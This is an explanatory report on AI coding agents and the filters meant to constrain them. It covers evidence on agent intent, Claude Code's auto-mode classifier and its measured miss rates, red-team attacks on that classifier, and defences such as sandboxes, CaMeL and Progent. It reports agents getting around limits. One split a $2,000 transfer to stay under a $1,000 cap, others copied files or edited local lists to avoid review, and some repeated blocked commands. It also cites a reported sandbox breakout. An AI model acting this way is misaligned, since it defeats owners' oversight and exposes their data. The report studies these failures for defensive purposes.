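In three of the combinations, all in cybersecurity, the models often used the risky tool without trying the normal one, much as GPT-5.4 nano copied the customer file without trying to move it. The tool list in those combinations described the risky tool as covered by an authorised change request, which the models may have treated as enough permission to use it.

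### Knowing a rule and following it

A model that can state a rule correctly may still break it once it has tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and explicitly banned splitting payments to get under the limit. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. With a transfer tool and the same prompts, it broke them or tried to in 63% of runs with plain requests and 85% of runs where the request called the transfer an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B followed the rules on plain requests but broke them or tried to in 76% of runs with the internal-adjustment wording.

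In one run, an agent asked to transfer $2,000 said it would use two transactions, then sent $1,000 twice. Nobody had suggested splitting the transfer, and the host hadn't refused anything yet.

Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking hides how often agents try to break rules. For one group of prompts, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs when the host blocked violations, but completed one in only 41% when the host allowed them. They attribute the gap to enforcement, but the lower figure comes from the runs without enforcement, so something else must explain it. Their advice to count attempts as well as completed violations is still sound. Lian and colleagues did this, and so could tell that their wider rule had held without changing what the agents tried to do.

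An agent may also stop following a rule as a session grows longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models read a file of formatting rules early in a debugging session, then checked whether they still followed the rules up to 25 turns in. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. The model included a required incident number every time.

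Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements persist is broader than the results support. Most of the decline in compliance came from the ban on bullet points. Mistral Large 3 also became less compliant with a ban on code blocks, but its compliance with bans on the first person and the word "however" barely changed. Gemma 4 followed nearly every rule throughout, and Qwen 3.5 often failed to include one of the required phrases. None of the eight rules Gamage tested was a security rule.

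If rules about security fade like this, an agent could disregard an early refusal late in a session without planning to evade it. Lian and colleagues' scripted runs were too short to show whether that happens. The host's own rule doesn't fade, and each refusal reminds the agent of it, but the agent gets that reminder only when it proposes something the rule covers.

### What would show intent?

Philosophers disagree about what intention is and whether a language model can have it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a definition that researchers can apply to software. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is one of its reasons for acting. This requires that the agent can influence the outcome and that the outcome affects what the agent is trying to achieve. Under this definition, an agent intends to evade a filter only if getting past the filter is part of why it chose its action.

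A reviewer can test whether an agent meant to get around a refusal by changing the filter and seeing whether the agent's action changes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind for reviewing an incident. The reviewer scores the agent's behaviour for evidence that it was pursuing a given outcome. A high score counts as evidence of intent, and a low score counts as evidence against it. If the score falls between two thresholds, the reviewer generates and scores variations on the incident until there is enough evidence or a set limit is reached, so some incidents may end without a verdict.

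With the hint, GPT-4o mini switched tools as often after a fault, when there was no policy to evade, as after a denial. Its behaviour looks like an attempt to repair a failure, and the comparison gives no sign that the model switched partly to beat the policy. This doesn't prove that the model misread the denial, since it may have understood the refusal and given it no weight.

A step is better evidence of intent if it would help the agent get past a rule but not a fault. Splitting a $2,000 payment in half is such a step, because it makes little sense without the $1,000 limit. That agent evidently split the payment to get under the limit, though it announced the plan openly and its only goal was to complete the transfer.

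A preference for forbidden tools over permitted ones that could do the same task would also be informative. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a test in which agents choose among six tools that can all complete the task, three of which have more power than it needs. An agent that picks one of those three didn't need to, although it may have chosen the tool only because of its name.

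An agent that broke rules deliberately might also do so more when it had more to gain and less when it knew it was being watched. Qi and colleagues found little sign of the first pattern. After the normal tool failed permanently, greater pressure on the agent reduced its use of the risky tool in 43 of 168 comparisons, increased it in 28 and left it unchanged in the rest. Each comparison had at most six runs per side, so the study could easily have missed small effects. Telling the models that they were being evaluated reduced use of the risky tool in about three-fifths of cases after a permanent failure, but the effect was weak and disappeared when the normal tool was only delayed.

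An agent that doesn't mention a refusal isn't necessarily hiding it. In the nine runs where GPT-4o mini put the customer file in the vendor's folder after a refusal, it told the user that the job was done and didn't mention the policy. This would suggest concealment if the model usually mentioned the storage faults it had worked around, but if it leaves those out too, the omission is just how it reports success. An agent's written reasoning might show whether it was hiding the refusal in some cases, but Google's accidental penalty showed that training can stop a model from admitting to a behaviour without stopping the behaviour.

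Reports from outside the laboratory are even harder to interpret. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents gathered from public sources, notes that an agent that deletes the wrong files may have a conflicting goal or may have misunderstood its instructions. The study's scoring therefore assumes an ordinary error when the evidence is unclear. This is reasonable for now, but misunderstanding will become a less plausible explanation as models get better at following instructions.

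Someone choosing a filter can make much of that decision without knowing what the agent intended. The customer list reaches the vendor whether the agent was evasive, careless or unaware of the rule, and Anthropic gives the same defence, blocking the action, for all four reasons it lists.

Intent matters more for the easier remedies. Removing hints from denials worked because most of the agents needed encouragement to continue. It would do little against an agent determined to produce the effect, which would look for another route anyway. Intent also affects where an owner should look for trouble. A determined agent may leave refusals in the log, but when an agent copies a file with a tool the filter doesn't cover, the copy shows up only in the folder.

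## Do filters that judge meaning work better?

In Lian and colleagues' test on real software, a rule against moving the customer file did not stop agents from copying it. A semantic filter should avoid that mistake, because its model can recognise that moving and copying would both put the file in the vendor's folder. Such filters do recognise reworded text better than word lists do. But many of their errors occur because the filter lacks information about what the user has allowed, or because the text of a command doesn't show what the command will do.

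### Recognising disguised text

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested how well language models detect coded language, in which writers hide their meaning from outsiders. Two people labelled 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky and found coded language in 44.8% of them. The researchers scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector finds most of the coded posts and flags few ordinary ones.

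Four older methods, which rely on words or strings of characters, scored between 0.51 and 0.68. Three recent language models scored between 0.77 and 0.82 with plain instructions, and between 0.82 and 0.84 when the instructions included a list of eleven ways to disguise a word. With the list, GPT-5.4 caught 95% of the posts containing ciphers and similar codes, compared with 59% without it. Overall, GPT-5.4's best scores imply that it missed about 23% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest.

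Models do worse in Chinese. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, 900 of them coded. The title comes from a reviewer's pun, in which the Chinese for "not tasty", spoken quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper" and "eat". Five models scored between 0.46 and 0.78. Newer models have not solved the problem. When Firoozfar and colleagues tested three on 800 of the same reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.81 with the list of disguises, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.67 and DeepSeek V4 reached 0.57.

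Both collections contain far more coded language than a platform would normally see. When Wan and colleagues labelled 5,391 restaurant reviews without selecting for coded language, they found 19 coded reviews, or 0.35%. In 10,000 such reviews, a detector with GPT-5.4's error rates on English posts would find about 27 of the 35 coded reviews and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend their method for a first screening, not automatic enforcement. A filter on an agent's actions has the same problem, because most of a coding agent's actions are harmless.

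### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode deals with this by checking doubtful actions twice. It replaces the person who would otherwise approve each action with a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Auto mode began as an option, and Anthropic has since made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. An action goes through these steps:

1. The host applies its deny and ask rules.
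2. The host lets some actions skip the classifier: reading and searching, editing files inside the project, and running commands that match a narrow allow rule. It suspends broad allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command.
3. Other actions go to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it raises no objection, the action runs.
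5. If it objects, a second stage examines the same material, reasons in writing and gives the final verdict.
6. A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed, up to the limit of three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

The exemptions in the second step save time, and Anthropic argues that users can review edits inside a project through version control, which records every change. The exemption for narrow allow rules brings back a weakness of word lists. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a command matching an allow rule may include a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee. Owners can remove this weakness with a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands.

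The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and the outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on tests of overeager actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well as the explanations and outputs, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

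Withholding the outputs removes useful evidence. If an agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it made up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts from outside the conversation, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Within those limits, the classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must consider what the script does, even if the command that starts it looks harmless. A word list applied only to that command would match nothing.

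### What Anthropic found in March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False positives, ordinary use | False negatives, real overeager actions | False negatives, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
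| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would refuse 850, and the two stages together would refuse 40. But adding the second stage more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Against a filter with a 17% miss rate, an agent that made three independent attempts would get an action through at least once 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³).

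The 17% itself is uncertain, because it rests on so few cases. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that would fit such a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 9/52, *n* is 52, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.196 ± 0.102, so the true share of overeager actions that the classifier misses could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

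The formula doesn't cover the uncertainty that comes from how the cases were chosen. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, which may make the results look slightly better than they would on new ones.

### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a mass deletion or a forced push, which overwrites the history of shared code. But it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, has not mentioned a forced push, and approving one action does not approve all similar ones that follow.

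A word list fails when it doesn't match a dangerous command. Here the classifier had identified the command as dangerous, so giving it more information about commands would not have helped. It had no clear statement of what the user wanted, and its guess was too permissive. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

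According to Anthropic, the current rules include hard denials, which apply whatever the user says and by default cover sending data to untrusted places. A listed exception overrides a softer denial, as does a user message that specifically describes the action the agent is about to take. For example, a user can permit a forced push by writing "force-push this branch", but "clean up the repo" is too general.

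*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much power agent defences leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried when the user's own message specifically asked for it. It refused some calls when the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, the developer's background instructions to the model. Trusting the user's message is reasonable as long as the user really wrote it, but anyone who can write in the user's name can also consent to calls.

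### The classifier against human reviewers

The obvious alternative is to ask the user about each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial of this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

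| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would also have been a poor second line of defence, since they stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

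This is strong evidence against relying on routine approval. It is weaker evidence about careful review, because the testers were working in an artificial environment and had none of their own files to lose. In ordinary use, though, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The trial also favoured the classifier because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. It tested the ability to recognise danger, which the classifier does well, and not the ability to judge whether the user had consented.

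Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

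### Why an independent test found 81% missed

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on cases where the only difficulty was judging what the user had permitted. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old branches of code. Many were vague about which items the agent could act on, and the forbidden items closely resembled the permitted ones. An answer key listed what was permitted in each case. The agent attempted 142 actions outside the permitted scope, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81%.

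Of those 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier. The simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, and when the usual command wasn't available, the agent edited the lists directly. Auto mode doesn't check such edits. Ji and colleagues thought the agent was using the most convenient tool rather than attempting evasion. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since editing a local file would not normally delete anything from cloud storage, but the gap is real for projects that keep live configuration in files.

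The classifier also performed badly on the actions it did review, missing 64 of 91 forbidden ones (70%) and refusing 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%). Across all actions, auto mode was stricter on shared production systems than on development systems, but not much more accurate. It refused 35% of permitted actions on production systems, compared with 9% on development systems, and still missed 75% of forbidden ones, compared with 88%.

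Ji and colleagues say that their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used overeager actions from real work and they deliberately tested the edge of what the user had authorised. A November study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests a more specific explanation. It compared Claude Code, Codex and another coding agent, Qwen Code, on the same 128 tasks. Claude Code's filter missed 54% of the forbidden actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the rule against deleting other people's files appeared only in the answer key.

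When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again, the filters did far better.

| Filter | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly refused, original request | Wrongly refused, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Much of the 81% therefore reflects missing information, but the classifier also fell short of its design. Anthropic designed it to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should have refused many of these guesses. The improvement is also a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and few users would describe the limits of a task so completely.

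Yang and colleagues found that a stronger model didn't make up for the lack of a stated rule. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more forbidden actions when given stronger models. Claude Code's misses appeared to fall from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model declined to answer any second-stage questions, and the host blocks an action when it gets no verdict. More information about the affected items didn't help until the rules were explicit. In a separate test that gave nine models a common procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs then cut them to 2%.

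A filter can fail to follow even a clear rule. In one run, Codex's filter rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

A classifier's verdicts also vary between runs. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent may therefore get a blocked command past a classifier by repeating it exactly, which makes the limit on refusals more important than it is with a word list, which gives the same answer every time.

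The published miss rates for auto mode follow from what each test asked of it:

| Test | Forbidden actions | Why they were forbidden | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial leaks | 1,000 | They sent data to the wrong place | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 | They were clearly dangerous | 11% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | They went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
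| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 24 | They broke a stated limit | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | They usually broke an unstated limit | 54% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | They fell outside the answer key | 81% |

Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. On tasks like these, a clear instruction to the agent may help more than a better filter.

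### When the text doesn't show the effect

A filter must predict what a command will do, even if it has a perfect description of what the user wants. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project's own tool, and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. A filter that uses only the conversation and the command cannot tell the two apart.

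The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time with no filter and 62.7% of the time with auto mode, which ran on a substitute model from OpenAI. A stricter filter, a model that examined the whole conversation, cut harm to 17.6% but refused 61.8% of the safe twins.

Some of this difficulty is permanent. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has it or none does. Suppose a perfect filter could tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. For any program *P* that deletes nothing, we could write a second program that runs *P* and deletes a file once *P* finishes. The filter's verdict on the second program would reveal whether *P* finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

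The theorem rules out a filter that gives the right answer for every possible program. It still allows one that is right about nearly all the commands people use, or one that is always right about a short list of simple tools. It also allows a filter that catches every forbidden action by refusing whatever it can't verify, but such a filter will refuse some safe actions too. When Wu and colleagues had a model predict each command's effects from the command and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, but the filter still refused 61.8% of the safe twins.

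A host can also run the command in an isolated copy of the machine and see what happens. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, does this with the network switched off. It gives a second model a short report of the files that changed, any secrets the command read and any connections it attempted, and then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the system refused only 1% of the safe twins. A trial run shows only what a program did on one occasion, so this doesn't contradict Rice's theorem. A program that behaves differently later, or when it detects the isolated copy, could still pass.

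### Harmless parts, forbidden whole

A filter that judges every action correctly may still fail to prevent a forbidden result. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov and colleagues argued that someone can get a forbidden answer from a language model by obtaining it in harmless pieces and putting them together. A filter that judges one answer at a time has no reason to refuse any of the pieces. The agent that sent $1,000 twice to get around a $1,000 limit did something similar.

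This rules out any guarantee that rests on approving steps one by one, even if every verdict is correct. A filter that considers the steps together can still catch the combination. Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier actions in a session, so it could in principle connect the second payment with the first. That becomes harder when the steps are spread over several sessions or agents, because each filter may receive only part of the record. Glukhov and colleagues wrote about information, which a person can assemble where the filter can't check it. The combined result of an agent's actions, such as a bank balance that is $2,000 lower, often appears on a system that the owner controls, where a later check can find it. Nobody has measured how often semantic filters for agents miss such combinations, and Wu and colleagues left them out of their tests.

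### Attacks on the classifier

A classifier can also become a target of optimisation. Anthropic recognised this and had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode for two weeks, then strengthened the classifier against the attacks that worked. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never had access to. On that hidden set, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had seen. But Apollo measured it with existing attacks, so the 7% doesn't show how the classifier would do against someone who kept adjusting to its refusals.

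In another outside test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without it, and the attacks were tuned to an older Claude model.

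## Do limits on outcomes work better?

In principle, an outcome-based limit works whatever command the agent chooses, and nobody has to predict what that command will do. In the ten-route example, one such limit replaces all ten rules. But somebody must describe the forbidden result in terms that software can recognise, which is easy for a protected folder and much harder for a secret or a purpose.

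### Four forms of limit

Suppose an owner wants to stop an outside vendor from getting a customer list. The owner or the model's developer can limit that outcome in four ways.

| Form | How it would protect the list | What it must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the ability | The operating system stops the agent's account from writing to the vendor's folder or connecting to the vendor's server | The account, the folder and the server |
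| Tracking data | The host labels the list as private, passes the label on to anything made from it, and refuses to send labelled data to the vendor | Where each piece of data came from and who may receive it |
| Checking the resulting state | The host lets the agent work on a copy, compares the result with what the owner accepts, and keeps or discards it | Every change, and which changes are acceptable |
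| Penalising the effect in training | The developer's software lowers the model's reward whenever the list reaches the vendor | That the list has reached the vendor, by whatever route |

A penalty in training only changes what the model tends to do, and can't stop the agent if it later does otherwise. The other limits restrict the agent while it works. Permissions apply when a program tries to open a file or a connection, and data tracking applies when the agent calls a tool. A check on the resulting state runs after the change, while the host can still undo it.

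### The price of tighter permissions

Permissions are the simplest of these limits, but they also hinder honest work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Permission Denied*. They built Boundary-Bench, which adds restrictions to an existing test, and ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent tried each task three times at each of three restriction levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

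| Level | Account | Network | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Administrator | Open | Writable |
| Non-root | Ordinary user | Open | Whatever an ordinary user may change |
| NIST-derived high | Ordinary user with no way to regain administrator rights | 205 approved addresses and address patterns, plus the agent's own vendor | Writable only in the workspace and a few other places |

The strictest level is named after a US government catalogue of security controls. The operating system enforced the limits on every program an agent started, so the same restrictions applied to a command inside a script as to one the agent ran directly. Nobody told the agents about the limits, and when they hit one, they saw only an ordinary system error.

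At the strictest level, all 12 agents' task success rates fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their running costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

| Agent's model | Success, control | Success, strictest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21.4% |

Some of the loss was unavoidable, because seven of the 89 tasks required something the policy forbade at the strictest level, such as installing a program in a protected directory. Davidovich and colleagues found that the other 82 remained solvable at that level, 50 with the benchmark's own solution and 32 with one they wrote. On those 82 tasks, success fell by only 2.4 to 13.5 points.

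Most of that loss came from taking away administrator rights. Average success on the solvable tasks was 72.5% without restrictions, 66.9% for ordinary users and 65.1% at the strictest level. An owner who already runs agents as ordinary users therefore loses little more success by also restricting files and the network, although costs rose again for 10 of the 12 agents.

The damage was also fairly predictable. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked, and from 73.8% to 71.8% on the other 50, a drop that could be chance. Before any agent starts, an owner can therefore run known solutions under a new policy to see which kinds of work will suffer. With three runs per task, small differences between agents mean little, but the direction was the same for all 12 agents.

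### What the agents did when blocked

Blocked agents rarely gave up. On the solvable tasks, the share of runs that failed by stopping early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Even successful restricted runs used 26% more tokens (the units of text a model processes and its user pays for) than successful unrestricted runs by the same agent on the same task.

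Davidovich and colleagues looked more closely at two tasks, which they gave to GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times each with and without the strictest limits. With the limits, the typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The added cost came almost entirely from workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked method and rebuilt its tools from source code or found substitute data.

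These workarounds did no harm, because the limits applied to what the agent could change or reach. An agent that rebuilds a tool inside its own workspace stays within the limit and still finishes the job. Under such limits, the persistence that gets an agent past a word list only adds time and expense.

About a third of the runs with complete records (675 of 2,051) hit at least one limit. Network refusals made up 90.5% of the 5,800 blocked actions, mostly because the same runs were refused repeatedly. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, while each run blocked from writing a file was blocked exactly once. The records don't show whether an agent chose to retry or a download program retried automatically, so the repeated refusals aren't good evidence that the agents were persistent.

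The network limit also controlled less than it might seem to. The policy blocked 21 of the 30 internet domains used in the benchmark's own solutions, but the network limit alone made only one task impossible because approved sites offered equivalents for everything else. Those equivalents help with legitimate work, but they also mean that an owner can't rely on a list of addresses to keep an agent from obtaining a particular file.

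Boundary-Bench measures the drawbacks of limits but doesn't test whether they hold against an agent that attacks them. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews, describes how OpenAI models broke out of a closed test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. A word list can fail even when it works exactly as written, whereas a sandbox normally fails because of a flaw or a wrong setting. But agents that are good at finding flaws will make sandbox failures more common.

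### An account, a command, a path or a purpose

Even a flawless sandbox can only enforce rules it can express. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a case where none of the available boundaries could express the necessary rule. Roy uses a coding agent on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models, which the agent must not read because whatever it reads leaves the machine. But the compiler has to read them to turn the source code into a working program, and the agent runs the compiler and needs its error messages.

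Roy identified 15 ways for the contents of a protected file to reach the model and judged which of them each boundary covered.

| Boundary | What it names | Ways covered, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Container, the isolated environment in which the agent runs | An account and the folders it can reach | 0 |
| Permission rules | The text of a command, or a path | 3 |
| Sandbox | A path | 9 |
| Instruction file | A purpose | 0, because it enforces nothing |

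The container covered nothing because the protected files were inside the project folder that the agent needed. The sandbox did better than the permission rules because it could block access to a path whichever command was used. But it applied only to shell commands, while the permission rules governed the agent's built-in tool for reading files. Together, the sandbox and the permission rules covered ten of the 15 ways.

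These figures are one person's classification of one installation. Roy tried only two of the 15, and each stands for a class of actions, so the counts don't show how often an agent would succeed. They are more useful for showing what each boundary can express. The rule Roy wanted depends on why a program is reading the file. Only the instruction file could state that rule, and it had no way to enforce it.

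Roy's list of forbidden commands shows that a word list can seem nearly complete and still have gaps. Over five weeks it grew from 14 rules to 586, and successive revisions added 118, 13, 4 and finally no new command names. But the last revision still had to extend the rules for 15 commands, which the list had blocked for a protected folder but not for an individual protected file.

A path-based sandbox can't solve the compiler problem, because the agent starts the compiler and both run under the same account. If the owner exempts the compiler, the agent can use that exemption. Operating systems can enforce rules about which program reads a file, but an ordinary user usually can't install those rules, and the compiler's output would still need a separate limit.

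Roy's best alternative is to put the files under a second account and have the agent request builds from it. The second account has to filter its replies, since an error message may quote a protected line. If it returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent can no longer use error messages to correct its work, which was the reason for using an agent.

### CaMeL: permissions attached to data

Data tracking addresses a different part of this problem, because it follows information after a program has read it. A prominent example is CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind to protect agents from planted instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

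1. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts whatever the program needs, such as an email address.
3. The host runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels.
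4. Before each tool call, the host checks the labels against the owner's policies.

A planted instruction can change a value or affect which branch of the existing program runs, but it can't add a step to the program. The policies apply to the values themselves, for example by blocking an email that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Because labels of this kind are attached to the data, they should work equally well whether the agent moves a customer list or copies it.

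Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on groups of agents in which one delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it. CaMeL helped some models much more than others, because without it attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5.

Those tests had no policies switched on, so they measured only how well CaMeL protected the plan. They also provide little evidence about agents that overstep their limits without an attacker. If the planning model writes a forbidden step into the program, only a policy the owner has already written can stop it.

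The remaining 0.2% came from requests passed between agents. When one agent included untrusted data in its request to another, the second treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the group failed even though each agent followed its own rules. An extended version sends instructions and data separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

This protection makes agents complete fewer tasks. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 points, and the extended version lowered it by a further 3.2. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points with ordinary CaMeL, which leaves an average loss of about 27 for the other three. The planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, and stronger models are better at this. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to describe the format of every tool's output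 in advance to get reasonable performance.

Developers also pay for the extra model calls. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. *SPIDES* (2026), a data-tracking design for agents that use web browsers, reports a similar ratio with current models. Each task cost $0.37 to $1.42, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

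Better design, such as choosing carefully which agents talk to each other directly, recovers some of the lost usefulness. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that such choices can recover only a limited amount. To recover more, somebody has to decide when private data may lose its label.

### Progent: permissions attached to tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the permissions on tool calls instead. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and the host refuses any call that no rule allows. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first rules permit only a search for that email. If the list asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent needs more permissions. If one of those messages contains a planted instruction to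 forward the inbox to a stranger, no rule allows the agent to forward it.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. To keep an attacker from using this process to gain permissions, the host compares the set of calls allowed by the old policy, *A*(*P*), with the set allowed by the new one, *A*(*P*′). It accepts the change automatically only if:

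*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

New rules need approval if they allow anything the old ones refused. In the main tests, only 6% of updates did.

Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard test of planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Those results assume a careless user who approves every request for more permission. When a person reviewed the requests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. The first set of rules, left unchanged, cut the success rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from an allowlist the model wrote before reading anything untrusted.

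| | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the permission | Each piece of data | Each tool call |
| Successful attacks | 12.9% → 0.2%, average of five models | 39.9% → 1.0% with GPT-4o |
| Lost success on ordinary tasks | 21.6 points on average | Little |

The two designs were tested differently, so the table doesn't show which is better. *AgentSys* (2026) compared them directly on AgentDojo and found that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens and Progent 2.60 million. It also reports that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* proposes a rival design, so its comparison may not show either at its best.

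Progent is close to a word-level filter, since its rules match names and patterns in a tool call's arguments, but it works as an allowlist, and most of the tools in its tests do one narrow thing. If the agent had a shell, it would again be able to adapt its commands to get past the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent checks tool calls but not the text an agent writes in its answers.

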